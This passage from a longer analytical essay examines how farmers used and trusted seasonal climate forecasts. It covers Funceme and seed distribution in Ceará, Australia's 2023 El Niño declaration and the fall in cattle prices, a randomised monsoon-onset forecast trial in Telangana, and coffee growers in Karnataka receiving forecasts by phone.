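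The state of Ceará ran a programme called Hora de Plantar ("Time to Plant"), which offered poor farmers improved maize, bean, rice and cotton seed at half the market price. Farmers there tend to plant with the first rains and often have to replant when a dry spell kills the seedlings. To prevent that waste, officials kept the seed in warehouses until they judged that the rainy season had properly begun.

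It is unclear how far the seasonal forecast controlled seed distribution, although farmers believed that it did. From 1992 officials relied on a soil moisture model. Funceme collected daily rainfall readings from 184 stations, one in each municipal seat, and estimated how long the soil would stay moist enough for plants. A municipality qualified for seed once its soil could sustain a crop through eleven days without rain. The model did not use the seasonal forecast, but Funceme's technicians said they could lower the eleven-day requirement when they expected a poor season, so that farmers could use any chance to plant. Lowering it would have sent the seed out sooner.

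But Lemos and colleagues also report that the agriculture department waited for a favourable forecast before distributing seed, and that the Bank of Brazil lent less to small farmers when the forecast was poor. A farmer who heard a drought forecast on the radio and then found no seed or credit in town had good reason to link the shortage to the forecast.

A single release date also imposes one attitude to risk on everybody. Suppose planting costs a farmer 50 dollars in seed and work, and a successful crop is worth 400. Planting pays on average whenever the chance of success is above 12.5%. An official who has to account for wasted seed, and who will not eat the harvest, wants much better odds, as a lender does. One farmer told the researchers that "even if I plant and lose, at least I have a chance". The officials' caution was partly justified, because seed lost in a January dry spell can't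 be replanted in February. That risk is a reason to keep some seed in reserve, but not to withhold all of it.

### The success of 1992

Funceme's early reputation rested largely on one season. Golnaraghi and Kaul (1995) reported that the agency warned of drought in 1992, the governor toured the countryside vouching for the forecast, and farmers got advice on when to plant. They also reported that the harvest was far better than in 1987, an El Niño year without a forecast. Lemos and colleagues checked the state's production statistics and found very different figures. Banco do Nordeste (2013), a regional development bank, gives rainfall totals for both seasons that also differ from the published ones.

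| | 1987, no forecast | 1992, with forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall, 1995 account | 30% below normal | 23% below normal |
| Rainfall, February to May, Banco do Nordeste | 502 mm, 19% below average | 446 mm, 28% below average |
| Grain harvest, 1995 account | 15% of average | 80% of average |
| Grain harvest, rechecked by Lemos and colleagues | 36% of average | 61% of average |

In the 1995 account, the 1992 harvest was more than five times that of 1987. On the rechecked figures it was about 1.7 times as large. That difference is still substantial, and it is harder to dismiss because the bank's rainfall totals show that 1992 was the drier year.

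The timing of the rain could account for it. Lemos and colleagues point out that seasonal totals are a poor guide to harvests in a dry region, where a crop can fail in a year of average rainfall if the rain comes at the wrong times. The seed programme could also account for it. The programme didn't exist in 1987, so the comparison cannot separate the value of the forecast from the value of good seed. Two seasons would be too few to settle the question even if everyone agreed on the numbers. The forecast may have helped in 1992, but the evidence never supported the confidence that the government and foreign researchers placed in it.

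### How Funceme lost its credibility

The next year, Funceme forecast that the drought would end. Only 290 mm of rain fell from February to May 1993, less than half the average and the lowest total since 1958. The agency's president left soon afterwards. People who had heard the governor guarantee the previous year's forecast had little reason to see the miss as an outcome that a probabilistic forecast allows for.

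In 1997 Funceme's forecast was right, but the public still judged it a failure. The agency had forecast below-average rainfall, unevenly spread over the state and the season. Rain then fell in many municipalities in January. Funceme regarded this as pre-season rain, and the agriculture department held back the seed. The government had said it would distribute all the seed by 18 January, but distribution began in late February and reached some places only in April. By mid-season the rain had stopped, and farmers who had waited for the state's seed had little hope of a harvest.

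The farmers and the forecasters disagreed partly because they defined the rainy season differently. *Understanding how meanings get transformed in the dissemination of climate information* (Taddei, 2006) lists this definition among the unresolved confusions in Ceará. Funceme counted the season from February to May, so the January rain had no bearing on its forecast. But a farmer with an empty field and wet soil saw rain that the agency had predicted would not come.

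In the town of Tauá, after the local bank refused them credit, farmers carried a coffin with Funceme's name on it into the main square. A state legislator proposed to ban the agency from publishing its forecasts. But the agriculture department, not Funceme, had decided when to release the seed, and Lemos and colleagues argue that the department found it convenient to let the forecasters take the blame. Bank managers and extension agents admitted to the researchers that they cited the forecast when they turned farmers away.

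In the 1998 survey, 75% of households knew of Funceme's work and 6% believed its forecasts. In the most trusting of the six municipalities, 10% believed them. Some farmers said they expected the opposite of whatever the agency announced. Some of these remarks were probably jokes, but they suggest how low the agency's standing had fallen. In the weighted average that Lybbert and colleagues use for belief, expecting the opposite would mean giving the forecast a negative weight, which does worse than ignoring the forecast if it has any skill.

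That same year a strong El Niño brought just 270 mm of rain from February to May, less than in 1993. Funceme had forecast a dry season, but none of the six local authorities in the study prepared for it. Mayors had reasons to wait that were unrelated to the damage of 1993 and 1997. Emergency money arrived only after a drought had begun, and local leaders often gained politically from handing it out.

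In 2000 the agriculture department distributed the seed before Funceme published its forecast, and left farmers to decide when to plant. Some senior officials still thought this was wasteful. The programme continues, and the Government of Ceará's *Projeto Hora de Plantar XXXVIII* (2025) is the operating manual for its 38th edition.

Another department, Ceará's civil defence agency, used Funceme's work with much less trouble. It had to decide which municipalities got food, water and relief jobs in a drought, and local politicians had long steered that aid to their supporters. From 1997 its staff ranked municipalities by rainfall already measured, crop losses, satellite images of vegetation and social unrest. Mayors who objected could see the figures. The staff treated the seasonal forecast only as background, so they never had to defend a probability as though it were a fact.

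### Rain prophets and a pizza

Funceme also competed with Ceará's many rain prophets, local people who predict the season from signs in nature. Of the surveyed households, 80% knew of them or of similar traditional methods. According to Lemos and colleagues, people forgave the prophets' mistakes more readily than Funceme's because they expected a scientific agency to be right every time. Funceme had encouraged this expectation during its years of expansion by publicly claiming that its science was superior to the prophets' methods.

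Karen Pennesi, an anthropologist who worked with both groups, found that accuracy was only part of their rivalry. *Predictions as lies in Ceara, Brazil* (Pennesi, 2013) explains that farmers called the state's meteorologists liars because they distrusted the government, hoped for an optimistic prediction, and could compare the official forecast with the prophets' predictions. The Tech's *Weather Prophecy* (2007), summarising an earlier article of hers, adds that many farmers believed they had to plant whatever the outlook, and tended to favour the prophecies. If a forecast can't change what someone does, it makes sense to choose between forecasters on other grounds, such as which one is more encouraging.

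By 2010 farmers' stated trust looked quite different. *How much do farmers trust scientific forecasts, and why?* (Taddei, Pfaff and colleagues, 2011) surveyed 150 farmers in six municipalities of Ceará. They consistently said they trusted the weather agencies more than traditional methods, but fewer than 10% had used a scientific forecast to plan their farming in 2009 and 2010, while over 85% had used a traditional one. Trust may have recovered since 1998, though the two surveys asked different questions and a farmer could rank Funceme above the prophets without believing either.

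The researchers also found that farmers with irrigation gave the agencies grades 40% lower on average than farmers who depended on rain. Farmers with irrigation have more ways to act on a forecast because they can switch crops when they expect water to be short. Perhaps they judge forecasts more harshly because they have more opportunities to use them.

In *Improving Forecast Communication* (2007), Pennesi advised forecasters to look for words with both a technical and an everyday meaning, and to work with farmers' own concepts where possible instead of correcting them. Funceme had already begun training extension agents to explain its forecasts. It later changed the forecasts too, according to CASTAC's *Making Forecasts Work* (2023), an article on an anthropology blog. Funceme's early forecasts described scenarios of rain below, near or above average without giving the probability of each.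 In 2012 the agency began taking its probabilities directly from computer models instead of negotiating a consensus forecast with other institutes, a process open to pressure from people who wanted a particular answer.

In January 2023, Funceme's president, Eduardo Sávio Martins, announced a 10% chance of below-average rain, 40% of near-average and 50% of above-average. He asked the audience to picture a pizza with slices of those sizes. If you rotate the pizza and take a slice, you may get any of the three. Martins also urged journalists to make sure they understood before publishing.

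The pizza clearly shows that half of the possible outcomes are not above average. It doesn't address the complaint of Dona Maria, a farmer in Piquet Carneiro, that when Funceme predicts rain, it rains in other towns and not in hers. Martins dealt with that separately by stressing that the rain would probably fall unevenly. But the forecast still covered the whole state, so it had the same problem of scale that farmers in Zimbabwe had faced. CASTAC concludes that it is still unclear whether Funceme's improvements have led to better decisions.

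### Australia: a declaration about the ocean

Until 2024, Australia's Bureau of Meteorology showed the chance of an El Niño on a dial, with levels called Watch and Alert. The Bureau's *From La Niña to El Niño* explains that the dial was meant to prepare people for a shift in the chance of rain. *Did BOM’s El Nino forecast bomb the 2023 cattle market?* (Nason and Barker, 2024) describes how the dial moved in 2023. On 14 March the Bureau put the chance of an El Niño at 50% and switched to Watch. On 6 June it raised the chance to about 70%, roughly three times the usual figure, and switched to Alert. The World Meteorological Organization declared an El Niño on 4 July. The Bureau waited until 19 September to declare both an El Niño and a positive Indian Ocean Dipole, a pattern of sea temperatures that also tends to reduce rainfall in Australia.

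Those percentages all gave the chance of an El Niño rather than of low rainfall. The Bureau of Meteorology's *The Bureau declares El Nino and positive Indian Ocean Dipole events* (2023) gives no percentage for rain. It describes warm and dry conditions as "more likely" in parts of the country and links to a separate long-range forecast.

The statement reports that about two-thirds of Australia's driest years came during an El Niño, a figure that is easy to misread. A farmer needs to know instead what share of El Niño years were very dry. The Bureau counted around 15 El Niño years since 1960. If, for example, seven of the ten driest years from 1960 to 2022 were among them, then 47% of El Niño years would have been very dry, compared with 6% of other years. On those numbers, El Niño makes a very dry year much more likely, but more than half of El Niño years are not very dry.

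Some press reports left out the uncertainty. Australian Geographic's *Bureau officially declares El Niño event* (2023) reported the declaration as "meaning severe heat this summer", and Tasmanian Times (2023) used the headline "Declared El Niño Means Hotter, Drier Spring and Summer". AFDJ, a farm machinery magazine, treated the Bureau's caution as reluctance to break bad news, saying in *El Niño is official* that the Bureau had waited as long as possible, "not wanting to stampede the masses". Other reports were more careful, such as Sheep Central's *Australia’s weather bureau confirms El Niño is underway* (2023), which was written for sheep farmers and kept the words "more likely".

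Reports of a "super" El Niño had begun months earlier. The term refers to how warm the Pacific gets, and the Bureau didn't use it. The University of Melbourne's *Why the phrase 'Super El Niño' makes Australian climate scientists roll their eyes* explains that Pacific warmth is a poor guide to rain in eastern Australia. The strong El Niño of 1997–98 changed rainfall there very little, while the weak one of 2002–03 brought a severe rain shortage.

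### Cattle prices and the forecast

Farmers began selling well before September. Nason and Barker describe producers who remembered the 2019 drought sending sheep and cattle to market while many of their paddocks still had good grass and water. A livestock agent who commented on the article recalled clients talking about El Niño from autumn and selling by June to save feed. The Eastern Young Cattle Indicator, the main measure of Australian cattle prices, fell by 60% over the year, and Nason and Barker report that many people attributed the fall mainly to panic selling.

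The forecasts surely contributed to the price fall, but the price data can't show how much. According to Country News' *rural commodities feeling el ninos heat*, the indicator fell 21% in September, the month of the declaration. That month was also the driest September on record, with rainfall about 71% below average, so farmers were worried about dry paddocks as well as the forecast. Gerard Burg, an economist at the bank NAB, blamed low confidence about both current and coming conditions.

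The declaration itself can't explain most of the year's fall. If prices ended the year at 40% of where they began, then without September's drop they would still have fallen by about half (0.40 ÷ 0.79 = 0.51). The earlier Watch and Alert notices and "super" headlines may have contributed, but so may other factors, such as a large supply of cattle. Farmers had probably built up their herds over three wet La Niña years. Comparing sales records from districts with and without good pasture would give better evidence than a national price. The reports of sales from green paddocks suggest that the forecasts had an effect, but they are anecdotes.

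The warning was right for some farmers. Richard Golden, another reader who commented on the article, had moved 2,500 head of livestock by the end of June but was still in serious trouble by October, after the driest twelve months on record at his location. He had based his decision on both the climate indicators and the feed he had left in May.

Even farmers who ignore a forecast can lose money when other people overreact to it. For example, a hypothetical steer might sell for 600 dollars today. In a dry season, its owner would spend 100 dollars on feed and later sell it for 300, leaving 200. After good rain, it would sell for 900. Selling today therefore pays better on average if the chance of a dry season is above 43%. If other farmers rush to sell and today's price drops to 400 dollars, while the later prices stay the same, selling today pays better only if that chance is above 71%. A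 farmer with grass left would usually do better to wait out the slump, but one who needs cash or has run out of feed has to accept the lower price.

### The rain and the complaints

Queensland's rainfall in December was well above average, New South Wales had very heavy rain, and Victoria went on to have its wettest start to a year on record. Some farmers told Nason and Barker privately that they might be better off without long-range forecasts, and would rather decide by the grass and water in front of them. The opposite error had occurred in 2014, when a forecast of good rain in Queensland led farmers to plant in dry soil and keep their stock, and almost no rain came.

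Other complaints were about how the Bureau presented its forecasts. Its maps showed the whole continent in deep brown, even when the Bureau warned in a note beside them that such forecasts had not been very accurate in the past. Melanee Leather, a Queensland producer who had recently taken a course in weather forecasting, defended the forecasts as a good tool for decisions but thought the Bureau was "not always good at communicating" them.

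Andrew Marshall, a climate scientist who had recently left the Bureau to lead a climate programme for farmers in northern Australia, gave the fullest defence. He pointed out that El Niño's influence on rainfall usually weakens in summer, especially in the east, and that about half of past El Niño events had included heavy rain. The Bureau's summer forecast, issued on 23 November, had predicted below-average rain only for the northern tropics. For most of the country, it gave either no clear signal or a raised chance of a wet summer.

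This is a good answer to the charge that the Bureau predicted a dry summer everywhere, but it covers only the forecast of late November. In September the Bureau's climate manager, Karl Braganza, had said that warm and dry conditions were now more likely to persist in the east until autumn. That was a statement about likelihood, but a farmer who took it as a reason to sell wasn't simply misled by headlines. Farmers who sold cattle in September could not take them back if the forecast changed in November.

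El Niño arrived as predicted in 2023, so the forecast was not a false alarm in the sense relevant to a later study of coffee growers in Karnataka. People judged the Bureau on a forecast of summer drought that many of them had inferred from a forecast about the Pacific and a general idea of El Niño's effects.

### What the Bureau changed

In December 2024 the Bureau of Meteorology retired the dial, the Watch and Alert notices and its fortnightly update on El Niño and similar patterns. In *Improving how climate information is communicated to the community* (2024), the Bureau asks people to follow its rain and temperature forecasts instead, and promises clearer maps. It says past El Niño years have become a less reliable guide as the climate warms, while forecasts from its computer model use current conditions. The announcement doesn't mention the cattle market, but the change addresses the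 problem of 2023, because farmers with a rainfall forecast don't have to infer rainfall from El Niño, which so many of them got wrong.

The 2026 El Niño was the first test of the new approach. The Bureau still announced on 16 June that an El Niño was under way. Beef Central's *Bureau says El Nino underway in Tropical Pacific* (2026) reports that the Bureau also said outcomes could vary and that its long-range forecasts were the most reliable guide to the coming months. An ABC news story carried by WillyWeather (2026) nevertheless described an official declaration that "means much of the country is set to experience hotter and drier conditions". The same story cautioned that a record El Niño need not bring record drought, and CBA Newsroom's *El Niño brings fresh uncertainty for farmers* (2026) said drought was not inevitable. The coverage was more careful than in 2023, but any announcement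 that El Niño has begun still gives reporters an event to explain, and the simplest way to explain it is to say that it means drought.

Farmers also respond to how they expect other farmers to react. Australian Museum's *More uncertainty for farmers as El Nino declared* describes Paul Manwaring, a beef breeder in New South Wales who was thinking of leasing more land when the 2026 El Niño announcement came. He had second thoughts, partly because cattle prices might swing while he had a lease to pay. According to the article, prices often slump briefly after an El Niño announcement because many farmers sell cattle at once, then climb again because herds are smaller. A farmer who expects this has a reason to respond to the announcement even if he thinks it is a poor guide to his own rainfall.

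### Who decided and who paid

In Ceará, an administrative rule turned the forecast into a certainty. Officials had to either release the seed or keep it, and the bank had to lend or refuse, so a chance of poor rain became a yes or a no before it reached the farm. Clearer presentation of the odds would have helped very little, because a farmer who understood them perfectly still had no seed. Separating the seed from the forecast helped such a farmer more. Australian farmers could still choose for themselves, but headlines, maps, the Bureau's habit of announcing El Niño as an event, and their own memories of 2019 made the forecast seem certain. One reader of Nason and Barker's article added that lenders had also followed the forecasts and become reluctant to lend, which would have taken the choice away from some farmers, much as the Bank of Brazil did.

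The losses also differed between the two countries. When an Australian farmer sold a steer too cheaply, the buyer gained much of what the farmer lost, so the slump mostly moved money from people who sold in a hurry to people who could afford to wait. In Ceará, a field left unplanted produced nothing for anyone, and the family that went without the harvest was usually already poor, while the officials who had kept the seed in the warehouse lost neither food nor income.

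## Telangana: a randomised trial of monsoon forecasts

Nobody can say how much of the fall in Australian cattle prices in 2023 came from the forecasts, because every farmer in the country could hear them. In Telangana, a state in south-central India, five economists instead chose at random which villages would receive a forecast. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from the 2022 season. The economists also asked farmers what they expected before giving them the forecast, which the survey of East African herders had not done.

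### The forecast and its record

About 80% of Telangana's rain falls during the monsoon. Monsoon onset, the local start of sustained seasonal rain, comes in early to mid June on average, with a standard deviation of about 20 days. A late onset shortens the growing season. Burlig and colleagues estimate from Indian records that a three-week delay cuts rice yields by 2–3.4% and cotton yields by 5.2–8.6%, and the losses are similar when they hold total rainfall constant. Farmers have to choose their land, crops and seed before they know the onset date. The official onset forecast doesn't help them much, because it covers only Kerala, at the southwestern tip of the country, and onset there barely predicts onset elsewhere.

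The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany forecasts the monsoon's arrival in Telangana itself about 40 days ahead, using climate measurements from the preceding months. A forecast counts as correct if the monsoon arrives within seven days of the predicted date. When researchers applied the method to 1965 through 2015, it was correct 73% of the time. It was also correct in each of the ten years before the trial.

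If onset dates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 days, guessing the average date every year would be correct to within a week about 27% of the time. Within a typical Indian district, the standard deviation is smaller, about ten days, so the same guess would be correct about half the time. The forecast therefore appears to have skill, though less than "73% correct" suggests on its own.

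### Beans, a date and a track record

The researchers picked 250 villages with little irrigation and assigned 100 to receive the forecast, 50 to be offered insurance against a late monsoon and 100 to a control group. About 1,240 households took part. ICRISAT, an international crop research institute that has worked in the state for about fifty years, helped run the trial, so the forecast had the backing of an organisation that many farmers already trusted.

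In May 2022 interviewers gave each farmer ten beans to place on a calendar of kartes, local periods of about two weeks. The farmer first placed one bean for the monsoon in each of the past ten years. The interviewer then asked whether this year's monsoon would be early, on time or late, and the farmer moved the beans to match. The task resembles the one in which herders in Kenya and Ethiopia divided stones, but here the farmer started from the historical record and adjusted it, as a forecaster would.

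Farmers in the forecast villages heard that the forecast had been within a week of the true date in 37 of the past 50 years, including all of the last ten. An information sheet in Telugu, the local language, charted the hits and misses year by year. The 2022 forecast was that the rains would probably start between 11 and 19 June, pause until 29 June and then continue. The Potsdam model produces a probability for each possible date, but farmers received only one range of dates and the track record. This is closer to a deterministic forecast than a probabilistic one, although the track record showed farmers how often the forecast had been wrong.

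Telling farmers that the forecast had been right in each of the last ten years may have made it sound better than it was. A method that is right 73% of the time has only about a 4% chance of being right ten times in a row. Farmers could not tell whether the forecast had improved or the streak was luck.

The forecast for 2022 was also correct, at least by the researchers' definition. All 25 of their rain gauges recorded some rain in the predicted window, followed by the predicted dry spell. But the insurance contract defined onset more strictly, as 30 mm of rain within five days without a long dry spell afterwards. By that rule, onset was late enough at 13 of the 25 gauges to trigger a payment. Burlig and colleagues made the rule generous so that as many people as possible would be paid. But a farmer who sowed on the first rain and then watched the field dry out might not have said the monsoon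 came on time. Funceme and the farmers of Ceará had disagreed over much the same question.

### Good news for pessimists, bad news for optimists

Suppose one farmer expects the monsoon on 1 June, her neighbour expects it on 1 July, and both hear a forecast of mid-June. The forecast is bad news for the first farmer, who now expects a shorter season and should plant less. It is good news for her neighbour, who now expects a longer season and should plant more. A third farmer who already expected mid-June has no reason to change anything.

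These differences were large in Telangana, where some farmers expected the monsoon up to four weeks earlier than others. Almost half of the variation was between people in the same village. The researchers had planned to compare farmers who got good news with farmers who got bad news, but about 40% of farmers had expected a date inside the forecast window. The researchers therefore divided farmers into three groups by how early they expected the monsoon. The main results are similar with different cutoffs between the groups, which makes it less likely that the results depend on this change of plan.

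The table compares farmers offered the forecast or the insurance with control farmers who had similar expectations. The bracketed ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the reported standard errors.

| Effect of the offer | Control average | Optimists (expected early rains) | Middle group | Pessimists (expected late rains) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: land planted, hectares | 2.12 | −0.48 (−0.79 to −0.16) | −0.07 (−0.36 to 0.22) | +0.44 (−0.02 to 0.89) |
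| Forecast: share growing a cash crop, percentage points | 51% | +2 (−8 to 11) | +5 (−3 to 12) | +17 (5 to 29) |
| Forecast: spending on inputs | $1,443 | −$130 (−445 to 185) | −$57 (−300 to 186) | +$442 (79 to 805) |
| Forecast: farm profit | $971 | −$401 (−863 to 61) | −$119 (−499 to 261) | −$65 (−740 to 610) |
| Insurance: land planted, hectares | 2.12 | +0.64 (0.21 to 1.07) | +0.11 (−0.20 to 0.43) | −0.26 (−0.83 to 0.30) |
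| Insurance: spending on inputs | $1,443 | +$481 (60 to 902) | +$318 (0 to 635) | −$86 (−548 to 376) |

Optimists who were offered the forecast planted 22% less land, measured against the control average. Pessimists planted about 21% more, spent 31% more on inputs such as labour and fertiliser, and were much more likely to grow a cash crop such as cotton. The middle group hardly changed. Some of the individual estimates are very uncertain, partly because only 93 of the farmers offered the forecast were pessimists. But the difference between optimists and pessimists is clear for land, cash crops and spending.

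On average across all farmers, the forecast changed the land planted by −0.12 hectares (−0.34 to 0.10) and spending by 26 dollars (−161 to 213). Judging by these averages alone, one would wrongly conclude that farmers ignored the forecast. The surveys of herders and of Zimbabwean farmers avoided this mistake by counting anyone who changed a decision, but they could not show whether people changed in the direction the forecast implied for them.

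### Profits and living standards

The extra planting did not raise pessimists' profits. Heavy floods hit parts of the state in July, and more than half of the farmers reported losing crops to floods or storms. Among farmers who reported no such losses, pessimists with the forecast harvested 57% more than similar control farmers. Their profits were about 498 dollars higher, but the uncertainty range for that difference runs from 517 dollars lower to 1,514 dollars higher. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it could mislead because farmers who plant more have more crops to lose and may be more likely to report a loss.

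The flood may not be the only reason. *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that control farmers who grew a cash crop or tried a new crop had lower yields on average. A correct forecast can lead farmers to take up a crop they don't yet know how to grow well.

The researchers conclude that the forecast made households better off. Monthly food spending rose by 0.87 dollars a person (0.05 to 1.69), or about 7%, and an index of living standards rose by 0.06 standard deviations, which is only just statistically significant. This evidence is fairly weak, because the food result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested, and the researchers added the index after writing their analysis plan. The estimate for total consumption, which also includes things like medicine,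 clothing and alcohol, is a fall of 1.02 dollars a person (−4.39 to +2.35).

The gain in the index was largest among optimists, even though their farm profits fell. Optimists who received the forecast owed about $449 less than similar control farmers (range $916 less to $18 more), and they may have put more effort into businesses outside farming. Learning that a season will be worse than expected can help a family by keeping it out of debt, a benefit that farm profit doesn't measure. These optimists reported slightly worse mental health, though that result could be due to chance.

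### Insurance and the price of a forecast

The insurance paid out only if the monsoon arrived at least 15 days late, with a maximum of about 190 dollars for a delay of 30 days or more. It gave farmers no information about the coming season, so it had no measurable effect on when they expected the monsoon. But optimists with insurance planted 0.64 hectares more, while optimists with the forecast planted 0.48 hectares less.

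Burlig and colleagues explain that optimists already expect planting to be profitable and are held back mainly by the risk of being wrong, which insurance reduces. Pessimists expect a poor crop and see little point in planting more, even with insurance. Insurance therefore encouraged planting among farmers who were too optimistic about 2022, but not among those who were too pessimistic. It also made households 18 percentage points more likely to take out a farm loan, while the forecast made them 9 points less likely. The two groups' harvests are hard to compare because farmers in the insurance villages reported much more storm damage.

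The researchers also measured what farmers would pay. Each farmer named a maximum price, put the cash on the table, then opened an envelope containing a price set in advance. If the price was no higher than the maximum, the farmer bought the product at that price. Farmers couldn't gain by naming a false maximum, so their answers should be more honest than in an ordinary survey. The price was zero in 95% of the envelopes, and more than 85% of farmers ended up with the product they were offered.

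On average, farmers were willing to pay 1.08 dollars for the forecast and 1.29 for the insurance. Maize farmers in Zimbabwe had said they would pay about a dollar a month for a forecast, but in Telangana, where real money was involved, farmers offered about a dollar for the whole season. That is very little compared with the 1,443 dollars that control farmers spent on inputs. Each farmer could hope to hear the forecast from a neighbour, so the low price doesn't prove that they thought it worthless. Farmers who were already sure whether the monsoon would be on time offered about 46 rupees (roughly half the average price) less than those who were completely unsure. This makes sense, because information is worth less to someone who has made up their mind, but the range around the estimate, from 96 rupees less to 3 more, just includes zero.

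### Was the response proportionate?

When interviewers repeated the bean exercise in June, farmers in the forecast villages expected the monsoon on a date 26% closer to the forecast than control farmers did (range 2% to 49%). In the weighted average used earlier to describe belief, this corresponds to a weight of about 0.26 on the forecast.

A rough calculation shows what weight the record justified. If the errors in the farmer's expectation and in the forecast are independent and follow bell curves, the best weight on the forecast is

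w = s² / (s² + f²)

where s is the farmer's own uncertainty and f is the typical error of the forecast, both as standard deviations. The spread of the beans puts s at about 14 days. A forecast that is within a week 73% of the time has an f of about 6.4 days, which gives a weight of 0.82. Even a sceptic who thought the forecast would be within a week only half the time should have given it a weight of about 0.64, which is still above the top of the observed range.

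By this standard, farmers gave the forecast too little weight when they revised their beliefs. But they had never seen it before, and it covered the whole state rather than their own village, so some extra caution was reasonable. If farmers placed the beans carelessly, their beliefs would also look further from the forecast than they were.

Control farmers received no forecast, but between May and June they came to expect the monsoon about ten days later on average. Farmers with the forecast changed their expectations less, so part of the forecast's effect was to stop people from becoming more pessimistic. The published effects on belief are averages over all farmers, so they don't show directly that the forecast made optimists expect a later monsoon, although the optimists' smaller plantings suggest it did.

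Spending and planting changed much more than beliefs did. Burlig and colleagues combine land, cash crops and spending into an investment index. Among control farmers, pessimists scored 0.24 standard deviations below optimists and about 0.06 below the middle group. If the forecast had only made pessimists like the middle group, their investment should have risen by about 0.06 standard deviations. It rose by 0.31 (range 0.13 to 0.49).

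The forecast may have raised spending by more than the change in stated beliefs would suggest because it made farmers more certain as well as more hopeful, and a cautious farmer who feels more certain will risk more money. The pessimists in the control group may also have become gloomier by planting time, which would widen the gap between the groups. The true effect could also be near the bottom of the range, since the group was small. The extra spending isn't necessarily overreliance. That depends on whether it is profitable over many seasons, including seasons when the forecast is wrong.

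### One season with a correct forecast

The trial can't answer that question, because the forecast was right that year. Nobody knows how much a pessimist who had spent an extra 442 dollars would have lost if the rain had come a month late. If the forecast is right 73% of the time, a farmer who gains 100 dollars by following it when it's right will break even on average if he loses about 270 dollars when it's wrong. Running the trial in a different year wouldn't have solved the problem, since Aitken and colleagues have proved that no single season can measure a forecast's value.

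A forecast of an average monsoon was useful for the research because it was good news for some farmers and bad news for others, whereas a forecast of a very late monsoon would be bad news for almost everyone. If most farmers in a district cut back together, they would hire fewer workers and harvest less, which could change wages and crop prices. A trial with about five farmers in each village is too small to show these effects. They matter more now that the findings have helped to inform government decisions to spread such forecasts more widely, as reported in *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, a summary by the research network J-PAL.

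The trial also had only one version of the message, so it can't show whether farmers responded to the dates, the track record or ICRISAT's reputation. It can't show how they would have used a full set of probabilities either. Farmers' stated trust in the forecast rose over the season. It was slightly higher among those who had been flooded than among the rest (7.1 against 6.8 out of 10), so they do not seem to have blamed a correct onset forecast for a later flood. The coffee growers of Karnataka offer better evidence on how farmers react to a wrong date.

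### Where India's official forecasts had skill

India's official seasonal forecasts have a much longer record, with many failures. The India Meteorological Department has issued them since 1895, according to Binder (2013) in *Forecasting Profitability*, a blog post about the study of the same name. These forecasts predict how much rain the monsoon will bring, not when it will start. Burlig and colleagues, citing the economists Mark Rosenzweig and Christopher Udry, report that the correlation between forecast and actual rainfall is only about 0.2, or even negative, over most of India. A correlation of 0.2 means the forecast accounts for 4% of the variation in rainfall.

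The forecasts did better in a few places. *Forecasting Profitability* (Rosenzweig and Udry, 2013) used surveys that followed Indian farmers over several years. Farmers changed their planting-time investment in response to the forecast, more strongly where it had more skill and not at all where it had none. These responses accounted for a substantial part of the year-to-year change in planting investment. This is the best evidence so far that people can match their reliance to the quality of advice without being told how good it is.

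It is less clear how they managed it. A farmer who compared forecasts with rainfall would need about 16 seasons to detect a correlation of 0.5 with the usual margin of two standard errors, and about 100 seasons to detect one of 0.2. So a farmer could recognise a good forecast within a working life, especially by comparing experiences with older neighbours, but could hardly tell a weak forecast from a useless one. The trial also did not assign forecast skill at random. Places where rain is easier to forecast may differ in soil, irrigation or wealth, and those differences could explain part of the stronger response.

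Rosenzweig and Udry report that farmers who used skilled forecasts had higher profits on average, but also more variable ones. A farmer who plants more after a forecast of good rain earns more if the rain comes and loses more if it doesn't. Better advice can therefore make a household's income less steady, which is hard on a family without savings to get through the years when the forecast is wrong.

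They also estimate that Indian farmers invest only about a third of what would maximise their expected profit, presumably because they can't bear the risk. This may help explain the lower profits of the Telangana optimists. An optimist plants more than he would if he knew the true odds, which partly offsets his caution and brings him closer to the amount that pays best on average. Correcting his optimism makes his income safer but can also reduce it.

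A wrong forecast also affects people who own no land. Many rural labourers decide before planting whether to look for work elsewhere. Rosenzweig and Udry, in *Rainfall Forecasts, Weather and Wages over the Agricultural Production Cycle*, find that a forecast of good rain leads more of them to stay, which can push down wages at planting time. If the rain then fails, there is less to harvest and more people looking for work, so harvest wages can fall further than they would have without the forecast.

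In a later study, *Assessing the Benefits of Long-Run Weather Forecasting for the Rural Poor*, Rosenzweig and Udry (2019) report that migration and rural wages, like farm investment, respond to the forecast in areas where it is accurate. They calculate that forecasts this accurate across all of India would be worth tens of billions of rupees to farmers and wage workers together. But a labourer's wage depends on what landowners and other labourers do, so someone who rightly distrusts a forecast can still earn less because the rest of the village believed it.

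## Karnataka: what coffee growers do after a false alarm

The forecast in the Telangana trial was correct, so the trial could not show how farmers would have treated a wrong one. Coffee growers in Karnataka have since provided that evidence. In 2024, about 27,000 of them began to receive a rainfall forecast by phone every five days, and some of the forecasts were wrong. Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025), in *Weathering Climate Change*, measured how often growers answered the next call after a wrong forecast. They had also run games with some of the same growers, in which a computer chose the weather at random, using stated odds.

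### A forecast every five days

Karnataka grows more than 70% of India's coffee. Precision Development (PxD) runs a phone advice service there with the Coffee Board of India, and about 70% of the state's coffee farmers have registered for it. The new forecasts were recorded voice calls giving the rain expected over the next five days in a square about 18 km across. Some villages heard only an amount, such as 1 inch, while others also heard a probability, such as a 70% chance of rain. Growers can use the forecasts to decide when to irrigate, spread fertiliser or dry their beans. PxD later expanded the service to 50,000 farmers.

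These growers could see the result of a forecast every five days, or 73 a year. That is more than someone using one seasonal forecast a year sees in a working life, so the growers could learn from experience how good the forecaster was.

Before the service began, interviewers also told growers that over six years the forecasts had correctly predicted rain 92% of the time in one district and 96% in the other. These rates are less impressive than they sound, because the coffee districts get about three times India's average rainfall. Someone who predicted rain for every five-day period of the monsoon would also be right most of the time.

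### Games with stated odds

In July and August 2023, 1,212 growers played two games for small cash rewards. In the first, they chose which of two village markets a vendor should visit to sell hot tea, which sells better in the rain. The forecast might give a 60% chance of rain in one village and 90% in the other. Players staked between one and five points on their choice. A computer then drew the weather using the stated probability, so a 90% forecast had a one in ten chance of being wrong. In some rounds the goods sold better in dry weather, so players could not win just by picking the larger number.

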